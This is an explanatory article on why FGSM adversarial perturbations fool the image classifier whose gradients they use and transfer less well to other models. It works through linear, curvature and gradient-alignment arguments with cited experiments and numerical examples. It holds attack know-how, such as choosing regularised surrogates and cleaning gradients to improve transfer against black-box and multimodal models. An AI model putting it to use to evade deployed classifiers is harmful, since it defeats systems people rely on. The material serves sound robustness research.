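# Why single-step FGSM attacks work with access to a model and lose strength when transferred to another

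## The fast gradient sign method and the two ways of testing it

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) slightly alters an input to a machine-learning model, usually an image, so that the model gives a wrong answer. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method. In the paper's best-known demonstration, a change too small to see made GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network of the time, label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. FGSM needs only one gradient calculation per image, so it takes little compute to run over a whole dataset, and it remains a common first test of how easily small changes fool a model.

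Researchers can run that test in two ways. They can calculate the change using one model and feed the altered image back to that same model, or they can feed it to a different model. The results usually differ, often by a lot.

### From the loss to an altered image

A classifier is a model that takes an input and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Its answer is the label with the highest probability. For ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most experiments on FGSM, the list has 1,000 labels. The classifier receives an image as numbers, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel. Each value is normally a whole number from 0 to 255, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them.

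The loss is a number that measures how badly the classifier does on an input with a known correct label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, 50% gives 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30.

Training uses the gradient of this loss with respect to the model's weights, the internal numbers that training sets, whereas FGSM keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient contains one number for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Brightening the pixel raises the loss if the number is positive, and darkening it raises the loss if the number is negative. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, computes all 150,528 of these numbers in one backward pass. Inkawhich (2018)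 explains in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, that training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while the attack adjusts the input to raise it.

Write x for the original input, y for its correct label, L for the loss and ∇ₓL for the gradient with respect to the input. FGSM then produces

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function replaces every positive number with +1 and every negative number with −1, and ε sets how far each value moves.

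Suppose an image of a cat has only three pixels, with values 120, 200 and 64, and model A must classify it as "cat" or "dog". The model multiplies the pixels by −0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, adds the results, subtracts 0.14, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. Here the total is 0.50, which the standard logistic formula turns into a 62% probability of "cat" and a loss of 0.47. The gradient of the loss is about +0.019, −0.011 and −0.004, so the signs are +1, −1 and −1. With ε = 8, the altered pixels are 128, 192 and 56. The total falls to −0.22, the probability of "cat" falls to 45%, the loss rises to 0.81, and the answer changes to "dog". With ε = 4, the total would be 0.14 and the answer would still be "cat".

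The third pixel moved as far as the first, although its gradient was only a fifth as large. FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, which is the best choice when the model is linear.

### Perturbation size

The perturbation size, ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make to any single input value. This limit is written ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, a bound on the max norm, or L∞ norm, of the perturbation. Any number of values may change. FGSM changes almost every value by the full ε. The exceptions are values whose gradient is exactly zero and values that would leave the valid range. For example, a pixel at 250 with an upward step of 8 stops at 255.

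On the 0 to 255 scale, ε = 8 lets a pixel at 120 take any value from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range in either direction. With ε = 16, it can take any value from 104 to 136, a shift of up to about 6%. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept most of their experiments to ε of 16 or less because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, still used 16 for their benchmark, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) treats it as the common protocol.

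Values of ε are easy to misread because many authors rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, 16 becomes 16/255, or about 0.063. *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (2026), a study of medical scans, uses ε from 0.02 to 0.05 and converts 0.04 to roughly 10 on the larger scale. The panda picture's ε of 0.007 corresponds to 1 on the larger scale, because it is the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record when converted to GoogLeNet's own input scale. In the same paper, Goodfellow and his co-authors used 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixels from 0 to 1. That is about 64 on the larger scale, four times the usual ceiling for photographs. They argued that this was acceptable because each MNIST pixel in effect records ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits. From here on, values of ε are on the 0 to 255 scale unless stated otherwise.

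Iterative attacks take several smaller steps of size α and calculate a fresh gradient after each one; the plainest of them, I-FGSM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced as the "basic iterative method", starts from x₀ = x and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))}

where Clip pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original or left the valid range. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the same scheme and often starts from a random point within the limit.

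### White-box attacks and transfer attacks

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the tested model, including its weights, and can therefore calculate its gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that this is a very strong assumption, made mainly to test a system against the worst case. Few outsiders have the weights of a commercial malware detector or face-recognition service.

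An attacker without access to a model's gradients can still run FGSM on another model that does a similar job and hope that the altered input fools both. This is a transfer attack. The model that supplies the gradients is the surrogate (also called the "source" or "substitute"), and the model the attacker wants to fool is the target (or "victim"). In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) specify that the attacker has full access to one or more surrogates, has neither the weights nor the gradients of the target, and sends the target no queries while preparing the attack.

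Suppose the target in the three-pixel cat example is a model B that multiplies the pixels by −0.02, 0.05 and −0.03 and subtracts 5.28. Model B also classifies the original image correctly, with a total of 0.40. On the image that FGSM made from model A, model B's total is 0.08, which is above zero, so it still classifies the image as a cat. The step moved model B's total towards the wrong answer by 0.32, compared with 0.72 for model A.

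How closely the surrogate resembles the target varies from study to study. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) included pairs of networks with the same design, trained from different random starting weights. At the other extreme, *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) transfers attacks on malware detection from a neural network to a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. A random forest has no useful gradient, so FGSM can attack it only by transfer. A single figure for FGSM's transferability therefore means little unless both the surrogate and the target are named.

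Transfer attacks are one kind of black-box attack, a term that also covers attacks that query the target. Score-based attackers see the target's confidence in each label, while decision-based attackers see only the final label. Both can use this feedback to correct a change that is not working, and according to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A transfer attacker has no such feedback. Some schemes fall between the two because the attacker queries the target to train a surrogate that imitates it. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, judged that approach impractical for ImageNet because it takes too many queries. Here, "transfer attack" means one without queries to the target.

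An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. The targeted version of FGSM subtracts the step, x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y*)), to lower the loss for the chosen label y*. The difference is large on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, because an untargeted attack succeeds even if the model only mistakes one breed of sled dog for another. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) defines a targeted example as transferring only if the target model gives the same wrong label as the surrogate. From here on, "attack" means an untargeted attack unless stated otherwise.

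### Success rate and transfer rate

Suppose a researcher takes 100 images that the surrogate and the target both classify correctly, alters each one with FGSM on the surrogate, and shows the results to both models. The counts might come out like this:

| | Target fooled | Target not fooled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate fooled | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| Surrogate not fooled | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

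The success rate is the share of altered images that the tested model misclassifies. It is 70% on the surrogate, which is the white-box result, and 32% on the target. The difference, 38 percentage points, is the white-box to transfer gap. Some papers use other names for the success rate, such as "fooling rate" in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023). Others report the target's remaining accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Studies also differ on whether to count images that the model misclassified before the attack.

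The transfer rate measures what share of the images that fooled the surrogate also fool the target, which here is 28 out of 70, or 40%. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues tie it to an attacker who first checks each altered image on the surrogate and sends only those that work. That attacker would not send the four images in the table that fooled the target but not the surrogate.

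The two rates can rank attacks in opposite orders. If an attack tested on 100 images fooled the surrogate on 10, and 8 of those also fooled the target, its transfer rate would be 80%. Its success rate on the target would be only 8%, unless some images that failed on the surrogate fooled the target. An attacker with many images to choose from may prefer this attack, but one who needs a particular image to work would not.

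### The claim

FGSM is usually said to work well against a model the attacker has access to and less well against a different one. For example, when Dong and colleagues ran FGSM on Inception v3, a Google image classifier, the altered images fooled that network 72.3% of the time but fooled three other networks with ordinary training only 25 to 28% of the time.

Yet published accounts of how well FGSM transfers appear to conflict. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, a review article, calls FGSM highly transferable across architectures. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that PGD produces stronger and more transferable attacks than single-step methods, while *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) reports that iterative methods do better than single-step ones on the known model but worse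 on others. Part of the conflict comes from mixing two comparisons. One compares FGSM's success rate on the surrogate with its success rate on the target, and the other compares FGSM with an iterative attack on the same target. FGSM can succeed less than half as often on the target as on the surrogate and still outperform the iterative attack on that target.

The account also combines three claims that could be true or false independently. The first is that FGSM is strong on the model whose gradient it uses. This depends on the comparison, since random noise is easier to beat than an iterative attack with the same ε. The second is that FGSM weakens sharply on a different model, which depends on how large the drop is and whether it appears for every pair of models. The third is that perturbation size mainly determines the gap between the two cases. For this to be true, the gap would have to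 change regularly with ε, and ε would have to matter more than the choice of surrogate and target or how their developers trained them.

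## Why one gradient step works when the model is known

FGSM calculates the gradient once, at the original image, and uses it to choose the whole perturbation. If the gradient were the same at every point within the perturbation limit, no attack could do better, even with more steps. The gradients of real networks do change within that limit, so the strength of a white-box FGSM attack depends on how much they change.

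### The best step on a linear loss

Write g for the gradient at x and δ for the change to the input. With a constant gradient, the loss is linear:

L(x + δ) = L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker may set each δᵢ anywhere between −ε and ε. No term depends on any other, so the attacker can maximise them one at a time. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, which makes it ε|gᵢ|. Doing this for every input value gives δ = ε · sign(g), which is FGSM, and the loss rises by

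ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm of the gradient, is the sum of its absolute values. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, state the same condition for neural networks: FGSM is sure to find the worst perturbation if the gradient is constant throughout the permitted range.

FGSM can keep only the gradient's signs, discarding the information about which pixels matter most, because the limit applies to each pixel separately. Moving an unimportant pixel the full distance doesn't reduce how far the others can move. In the three-pixel cat example, FGSM with ε = 8 lowered model A's total by 8 × (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.01) = 0.72. A step proportional to the gradient, scaled so that its largest entry is 8, would change the pixels by 8, 4.8 and 1.6 and lower the total by only 0.56. If the limit applied to the Euclidean length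 of the whole perturbation instead, the proportional step would be better.

Model A is a logistic regression, a two-label classifier with score wᵀx + b, where w is the vector of weights and b is a constant. With the correct label y written as +1 or −1, the loss depends only on y(wᵀx + b) and rises whenever that product falls. FGSM lowers the product by ε‖w‖₁, the most any permitted change can. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore describe the method as exact for logistic regression. The loss is curved, so the actual rise can differ from the linear estimate. In the cat example, the predicted rise, ε‖g‖₁, is 0.27 and the actual rise is 0.34, but no other permitted change would raise the loss more.

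By the same reasoning, the classifier's answer changes once ε exceeds |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖₁. For the cat, this is 0.50 / 0.09, or about 5.6, so ε = 4 failed and ε = 8 succeeded. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses this ratio to show that a linear classifier has adversarial examples close to any input whose score is small compared with the weights.

With more than two labels, a single step can miss the worst case even on a linear model. The loss gradient blends the directions towards all the wrong labels, weighted by their current probabilities, so it gives little weight to the easiest label to reach if that label is improbable. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, showed that the nearest label in a linear model, by Euclidean distance, is the one with the smallest score gap relative to how fast the gap closes. They used this rule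 to choose target labels for an iterative attack on neural networks. The attack fooled ImageNet classifiers on images where AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks for measuring robustness, had failed. On two of those images, the labels that worked had the 18th and 52nd highest scores.

### Many small changes add up

Suppose a linear unit has 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, its weights all have size 0.01, and ε is 0.1 on the same scale. FGSM uses the sign of each weight to choose which way to move that input, so every input pushes the output in the same direction by 0.001, for a total of 1.0. If the attacker picked the signs at random, most contributions would cancel, and the output would typically move by √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03. For a logistic regression that gives the correct label a probability of 62%, the FGSM step lowers this to 38%, while a random step typically shifts it by less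 than one percentage point. The advantage over random signs grows with the square root of the number of inputs, from about 32-fold here to about 388-fold for a colour image with 150,528 values.

Goodfellow and his co-authors based their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the output changes by εmn, which grows with n even though no input changes by more than ε. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, and offered FGSM's success as evidence. In their 2014 experiments, a logistic regression that separated handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale. With the same ε on all ten MNIST digits, a shallow softmax classifier, the equivalent of logistic regression for several labels, misclassified 99.9% of the images.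 A maxout network, a neural network built from linear pieces, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1, on pixels rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5.

A shallow RBF network, whose outputs depend on how close the input is to stored reference points, did better. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of only 1.2% in those mistakes. This pattern fits the linear explanation, but the digit experiments used a very large ε. Goodfellow and colleagues also did not compare FGSM with an iterative attack, so their error rates show that the gradient's signs point in a harmful direction, but not how close the step comes to the most harmful one.

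Training on random noise gives a network little protection against FGSM, because random noise almost never lines up with the weights as FGSM's changes do. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes one maxout network trained on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another trained on digits with uniform noise of up to ε. The two networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM images, about as many as the network trained without noise.

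Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the argument from dimension because the score that the perturbation has to overcome grows with the number of inputs, as the perturbation's effect does. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling either classifier on 99% of the digits required a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel on the 0 to 1 scale, although the larger images had over 50 times as many pixels.

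This correction is fair, at least for enlarged images. The added pixels mostly repeat what their neighbours contain, so the score grows in proportion to ‖w‖₁. Adding inputs makes a linear model easier to fool only if the score grows more slowly than ‖w‖₁, for instance because the evidence from different pixels partly cancels. In either case, the advantage of aligned signs over random ones grows with dimension.

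Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples in the usual sense. The left half of each image was noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. Their classifier put nearly all its weight on the right half, so an attacker had to turn that half grey to reach the boundary, a change anyone would notice. FGSM is still the best attack on this classifier under a max-norm limit, but it needs an ε of about half the brightness range. When the loss is linear, one step finds the worst change within the limit, but the size of change needed to reach the boundary depends on how large the score is relative to the weights.

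The cause of adversarial examples remains in dispute. Tanay and Griffin proposed that a network's decision boundary can lie close to the data because it tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites Tanay and Griffin's objections to the linear explanation and proposes another cause, the high dimension of "machine perceptual manifolds", roughly the sets of inputs that a network treats as the same thing. The dispute doesn't affect the derivation of FGSM, which needs only a gradient that stays nearly constant within the perturbation limit.

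### How curvature spoils a single step

If the gradient changes along the way, the next term in the approximation of the loss becomes important. With s = sign(g),

L(x + εs) ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + ½ε² · sᵀHs

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives, whose entries give the rate at which each part of the gradient changes with each input value. sᵀHs measures how the slope changes along the FGSM direction. In the cat example it is about +0.0019, so the extra term adds 0.06 to the predicted rise of 0.27. The result, 0.33, is close to the true rise of 0.34.

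When sᵀHs is negative, the loss bends downwards and FGSM can overshoot. Suppose ‖g‖₁ is 0.1 and sᵀHs is −0.0125. The loss then rises by 0.3 at ε = 4 and by 0.4 at ε = 8. At ε = 16 the linear and quadratic terms cancel, so the loss does not change, and at ε = 20 the altered image has a lower loss than the original. The loss peaks at ε = ‖g‖₁ / |sᵀHs|, which is 8 here. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula and uses it to set the step length when training networks on attacked images. If the loss bends upwards, its method takes the longest step allowed. Overshooting is one way a larger ε can make white-box FGSM less successful, although a larger limit cannot hurt an attacker who is free to stop early.

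FGSM can also fall short by moving some pixels the wrong way. Suppose the gradient for two pixels is 0.10 and 0.02, and raising either pixel by 1 lowers the other's gradient by 0.004. With ε = 8, FGSM raises both pixels by 8. The linear formula gives a loss increase of 0.96, but the actual increase is only 0.70. Once the first pixel has risen by more than 5, lowering the second pixel increases the loss. The best change is to raise the first by 8 and lower the second by 8, which increases the loss by 0.90. An iterative attack with a step size of 1 starts in the same direction as FGSM, reverses the second pixel's direction when its gradient changes sign, and reaches the best change after 19 steps.

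Recalculating the gradient also reduces the error of each step. If an iterative attack divides ε into T equal steps, the curvature term for each step is smaller by a factor of T². These terms add up to about 1/T of the FGSM error if the curvature stays roughly constant along the path. In the overshooting example, the iterative attack would reach the peak near 8 and then move back and forth around it, or leave the line in another direction that still raises the loss. It can still get stuck on a local peak, and it needs T gradient calculations instead of one.

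### How linear real networks are

Most image networks contain ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The scores of such a network are exactly linear in the input until some unit switches on or off. The input space is therefore divided into many regions, each with its own gradient.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed a method that finds every boundary between pieces along a straight line. They applied it to lines from test images to FGSM versions that had fooled the network, and to lines of the same length in random directions. They reasoned that an image and its FGSM version should lie on the same piece if the linear explanation were literally true, but the lines between them crossed many pieces. FGSM lines also tended to cross more pieces than random lines. In one set of tests on networks with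 ordinary training, the median ratio of FGSM to random counts was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. They concluded that they had falsified the explanation's basic assumption.

They recognised that this assumption was stricter than the explanation needs, since neighbouring pieces can have almost the same slope. So they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path to the FGSM version. The average difference was over 250%, which they took as further evidence against the linear explanation.

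The count of linear pieces shows that these networks are not literally linear, but probably no one thought they were. Goodfellow and his co-authors had already described a maxout network's scores as "piecewise linear" along the FGSM direction. The 250% figure is a more serious problem, but it combines changes in the gradient's size with changes in its signs, and FGSM uses only the signs. When a logistic regression goes from 99% confidence in the correct label to 27%, the gradient of its loss grows 73-fold without any of its signs changing, and FGSM remains exact. A single step can therefore succeed even when the gradient changes a lot, but in that case ε‖g‖₁ does not reliably predict how far the loss will rise.

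Later theory explains how a network can have many pieces and still be nearly linear. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) studies networks with random weights and inputs of Euclidean length √d, where d is the number of input values. The output and the length of the gradient are both typically around 1. ReLU units switching on and off make the gradient hard to control over very short distances, but over distances well above 1 and far below √d, the effects of the switches largely cancel and the gradient hardly changes. One step along the gradient is then enough to flip the sign of the output. The length of this step stays roughly constant as d grows, so it shrinks relative to the input. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for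 a broader class of units.

The theorems that Bubeck and colleagues present as confirmation of the linear hypothesis cover steps along the gradient rather than its signs, and they apply to untrained networks. An FGSM step is also longer than the steps in the proof. Its length is ε√d, a fixed fraction of √d, which puts it at the outer edge of the range where the proof guarantees a nearly constant gradient. *Feature Averaging* (2024), which reviews these proofs, shows that adversarial examples also exist for a trained network, under different assumptions about the data. Melamed and colleagues prove near-linearity for trained two-layer networks, but only in directions that lead away from the data and only if the data fill a low-dimensional part of the input space.

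Measurements on trained networks support a loose version of the linear explanation. Melamed and her co-authors took two networks trained to resist attacks, one for ImageNet and one for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. They moved away from each test image in 100 small steps, up to an ε of 4 for ImageNet and 8 for CIFAR-100, and recorded how far the gradient drifted from its starting value. It hardly drifted in random directions. It drifted more along the gradient, where small changes accumulated, but the proportion was nearly the same on both datasets, even though ImageNet images have almost 50 times as many values. In their examples of successful attacks, the scores also stayed close to the linear prediction, while the networks seemed less linear around images that were hard to attack.

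Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the error of the linear prediction for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. The error was much larger for FGSM perturbations than for random ones, both in a network with ordinary training and in one with adversarial training, which uses attacked images. This agrees with what Sotoudeh and Thakur found by counting pieces. Part of the difference is expected because a random perturbation barely changes the loss, which leaves little to mispredict. Still, tests in random directions make networks look more linear than they are in the direction FGSM uses.

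Two papers from 2026 show that the curvature also varies with the task and the type of model. Teymourian and colleagues used a method that adjusts its step length during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the step stayed at the maximum permitted length almost throughout, which suggests a nearly linear loss. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, the step length kept changing. *When cheap gradients fail* (2026) examines quantum classifiers, whose gradients an attacker can only estimate from noisy measurements. In its simulations, the loss bent downwards along the true gradient and was flatter to the sides. A slightly wrong gradient therefore weakened the attack less than the linear theory predicts.

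Robust networks tend to be more linear than ordinary ones, which complicates the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same lines through input space in networks trained to resist attacks. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes an experiment in which the number of pieces near the training data dropped late in training, just as robustness improved. The formula ε‖g‖₁ suggests an explanation, because the damage from a step depends on how steep the loss is, and a loss can be linear without being steep. When the loss is linear but not steep, one step comes close to the worst permitted change, but even that change does little harm.

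Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM images at ε = 8 and compared the loss under FGSM with the loss under PGD during training. For more than 20 passes through the data, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss, so PGD's extra steps gained almost nothing. Then, within a single pass, the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within ε of it fell from 0.95 to 0.05, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. After that, PGD fooled the network on every image tested, while FGSM fooled it on only about 13% of them.

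## Why the same step loses force on another model

FGSM moves every pixel in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss. The target model has a different gradient at the same image, so some of those moves raise its loss and others lower it. The attack's effect on the target is the net of these increases and decreases.

### How much of the step survives

Write gₛ for the surrogate's loss gradient at the original image and gₜ for the target's. FGSM changes the image by ε · sign(gₛ), so to first order the target's loss rises by

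ε · gₜ·sign(gₛ) ≤ ε‖gₜ‖₁

The right-hand side is the rise that FGSM would produce with access to the target. The transferred step produces the same rise only if the two gradients have the same sign at every pixel where the target's gradient isn't zero.

Suppose an input has four values between 0 and 1, and the loss gradients are gₛ = (0.4, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1) for the surrogate and gₜ = (0.3, 0.1, −0.2, 0.4) for the target. The step made from the surrogate has the signs (+1, −1, +1, +1). These match the target's signs at the first and last values, which adds 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 to the target's loss per unit of ε. The two middle signs are wrong for the target and subtract 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The net rise is 0.4 per unit of ε, compared with 1.0 for a step made from the target's own gradient. If the target's margin (the rise in loss needed to change its answer) is 0.06, the attacker needs ε = 0.06 with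 access to the target and ε = 0.15 without it. At any ε between those two values, FGSM fools the target only if the attacker has that access.

The step kept 40% of its effect even though the signs agreed at only half of the pixel values, because the target's gradient was larger where they agreed. In general, if a is the share of ‖gₜ‖₁ that comes from pixel values with matching signs, the step keeps a fraction 2a − 1 of its effect, and here a is 0.7. At a = 0.5 the step has no effect to first order, and below that it makes the target more confident in the correct label.

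The three-pixel cat example happens to give the same share, since model B's total fell by 0.32 and a step made from B's own weights would have lowered it by 8 × 0.10 = 0.80. Published gaps are usually between results on the surrogate and the target, like model A's 0.72 and model B's 0.32. They therefore reflect both the mismatched signs and any difference in how easy the two models are to fool. To isolate the effect of the mismatch, a researcher also has to run a white-box attack on the target.

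### Why weak agreement still beats noise

A step that keeps a tenth of its effect may sound useless, but the full effect far exceeds that of random signs, which change the target's loss with a standard deviation of ε‖gₜ‖₂, where ‖gₜ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the gradient. The aligned step gives ε‖gₜ‖₁. When the n entries of the gradient follow a roughly Gaussian distribution, the ratio of the two is about √(2n/π). For a 224 × 224 colour image, with 150,528 values, that is about 310 standard deviations. (The 388-fold advantage given earlier assumed entries of equal size.)

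Suppose the surrogate's signs match the target's at 55% of the pixels, regardless of how large the target's gradient is at each one. The step then keeps 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 of its effect, which is still about 31 standard deviations. Even 51% agreement would leave about 6. The effect is smaller on small images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the full step has an effect of about 44 standard deviations, and 55% agreement leaves 4.4.

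The input gradients of two real networks can agree only weakly. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) compared two common designs, ResNet-18 and VGG16, after ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and found an average cosine similarity of 0.141 between their gradients. If the entries of the two gradients are jointly Gaussian, the transferred FGSM step keeps a share of its white-box effect equal to the cosine, or about 14%, and the signs would match at 54.5% of the pixels. To match the white-box effect, an attacker would need about seven times the ε, as far as the linear estimate holds.

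Yet PGD images made on the ResNet-18 fooled the VGG16 42.3% of the time at ε = 4 and 71.4% at ε = 8. PGD's extra steps may explain part of this. But the main reason is probably that ordinary networks have small margins, so these values of ε are many times larger than a white-box attack needs, and the attack can succeed even if most of the step is wasted.

If moving each pixel according to the sign of gₛ raises the target's loss on average, then following those signs is, to first order, the best an attacker who knows only gₛ can do. Leaving out pixels whose signs are doubtful would not help, because under a max-norm limit, moving one pixel does not reduce how far the others can move. But cleaning up the gradient can help if the surrogate's errors have a pattern. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), a paper on attacking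 commercial models that read both images and text, treats the surrogate's gradient as a mixture of a part shared across models and a part specific to the surrogate. It cites an earlier analysis that found the surrogate-specific part mostly in high frequencies, meaning fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. Sign-based steps give this detail the same weight as everything else. Other methods change how the gradient flows back through the surrogate's layers, and Wang and colleagues found in their benchmark that even early versions improved transfer substantially.

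### A bound with three factors

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the general form of this argument. They defined an attack's transferability as the target's loss on the altered input and approximated that loss as linear. For a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the best step on the surrogate is proportional to gₛ, and the target's loss rises by

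ε · (gₛ·gₜ) / ‖gₛ‖₂ ≤ ε‖gₜ‖₂

Dividing the left side by the right gives the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. For a max-norm limit, the same derivation gives the sign step and the formula at the start of this section. The cosine is then only a guide to how much of its effect the step keeps. In the four-value example, the cosine is 0.30, while FGSM keeps 0.40 of its effect.

Demontis and her co-authors drew three measurable factors from this analysis. The size of the target's input gradient limits how much damage an attack can do, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Gradient alignment determines how close a transferred attack comes to that limit. The third factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss, is how much the loss at a given point changes when the surrogate is retrained on a new sample of the same kind of data.

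Demontis and colleagues added variability, which does not appear in the bound, because an attack may climb to a peak in the surrogate's loss that is missing from the target's loss if the peak depends on the particular training sample. This reasoning suits iterative attacks better than FGSM, which doesn't search for a peak. With a single step, an unstable surrogate should instead weaken transfer by reducing gradient alignment, because if retraining changes many of the gradient's signs, those signs are a poor guide to any other model.

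To test the factors, they trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 digits for the targets and a separate 5,900 for the surrogates. They used five kinds of model with gradients, including linear classifiers and small neural networks, and trained each kind with light and with heavy regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple. Two results for the linear support vector machine (SVM) separate the effect of the gradient's size from that of its alignment. In each row below, the surrogate and target are the same kind of SVM trained on different sets of digits, and the perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most 1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

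| Regularisation of both SVMs | Cosine between their gradients | Target's error, white-box | Target's error, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.14 | 96% | 9% |
| Heavy | 0.88 | 19% | 14% |

With light regularisation, the target had a large gradient, and a white-box attack made it fail almost completely. But the gradient's direction depended so much on the training sample that an attack transferred from a very similar model barely raised the error above its normal 3%. Heavy regularisation made the gradient smaller and its direction more stable, so a transferred attack did almost as much damage as a white-box one. The gradient of a linear SVM is the same at every point, so curvature cannot explain the drop from 96% to 9%, and mismatched gradient directions alone can produce a large gap between white-box and transferred attacks.

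Across all 100 pairs of surrogate and target, the cosine correlated at 0.91 with the ratio of transfer error to white-box error at this perturbation length. The correlation was 0.69 in a second experiment on Android malware, where the attacker could add up to five features to each app. Demontis and colleagues also found that, for every kind of surrogate model, attacks transferred better when the surrogate was heavily regularised. On digits, with a perturbation length of 2, attacks made on the heavily regularised SVM caused an average error of 69% across twelve targets, compared with 22% for attacks made on the lightly regularised one. They advised attackers to choose simple, heavily regularised surrogates.

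The size of a model's input gradients indicated how easy it was to fool only among models of the same kind. The lightly regularised logistic classifier had the largest input gradients but was not the easiest to fool. This can happen because vulnerability depends on the gradient's size relative to the margin.

These experiments support the bound, but none tested FGSM. They used small binary classifiers and attacks that ran until the loss stopped rising, with limits on Euclidean distance or the number of features changed. For the linear models, the number of steps hardly matters because one step and many steps produce nearly the same adversarial example.

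Demontis and colleagues also tested transfer to random forests. A perturbation of length 1 made the forests misclassify roughly half of the digits, whichever surrogate it came from, even though a random forest has no gradient for the surrogate's to align with. They found that some trees split on tiny differences. One tree output "8" if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Random noise might have done the same, so a high success rate on a target is evidence of shared gradients only if noise of the same size does much worse.

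### Why separately trained models agree at all

The data are part of the reason. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) built a perturbation without using any model. They averaged all the 3s and all the 7s in MNIST, then shifted each digit by a Euclidean distance of 4 in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. This cut the accuracy of a linear model from 98.2% to 39%, that of a quadratic model from 99.3% to 51%, and that of a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network, the kind usually used for images, kept an accuracy of 76%.

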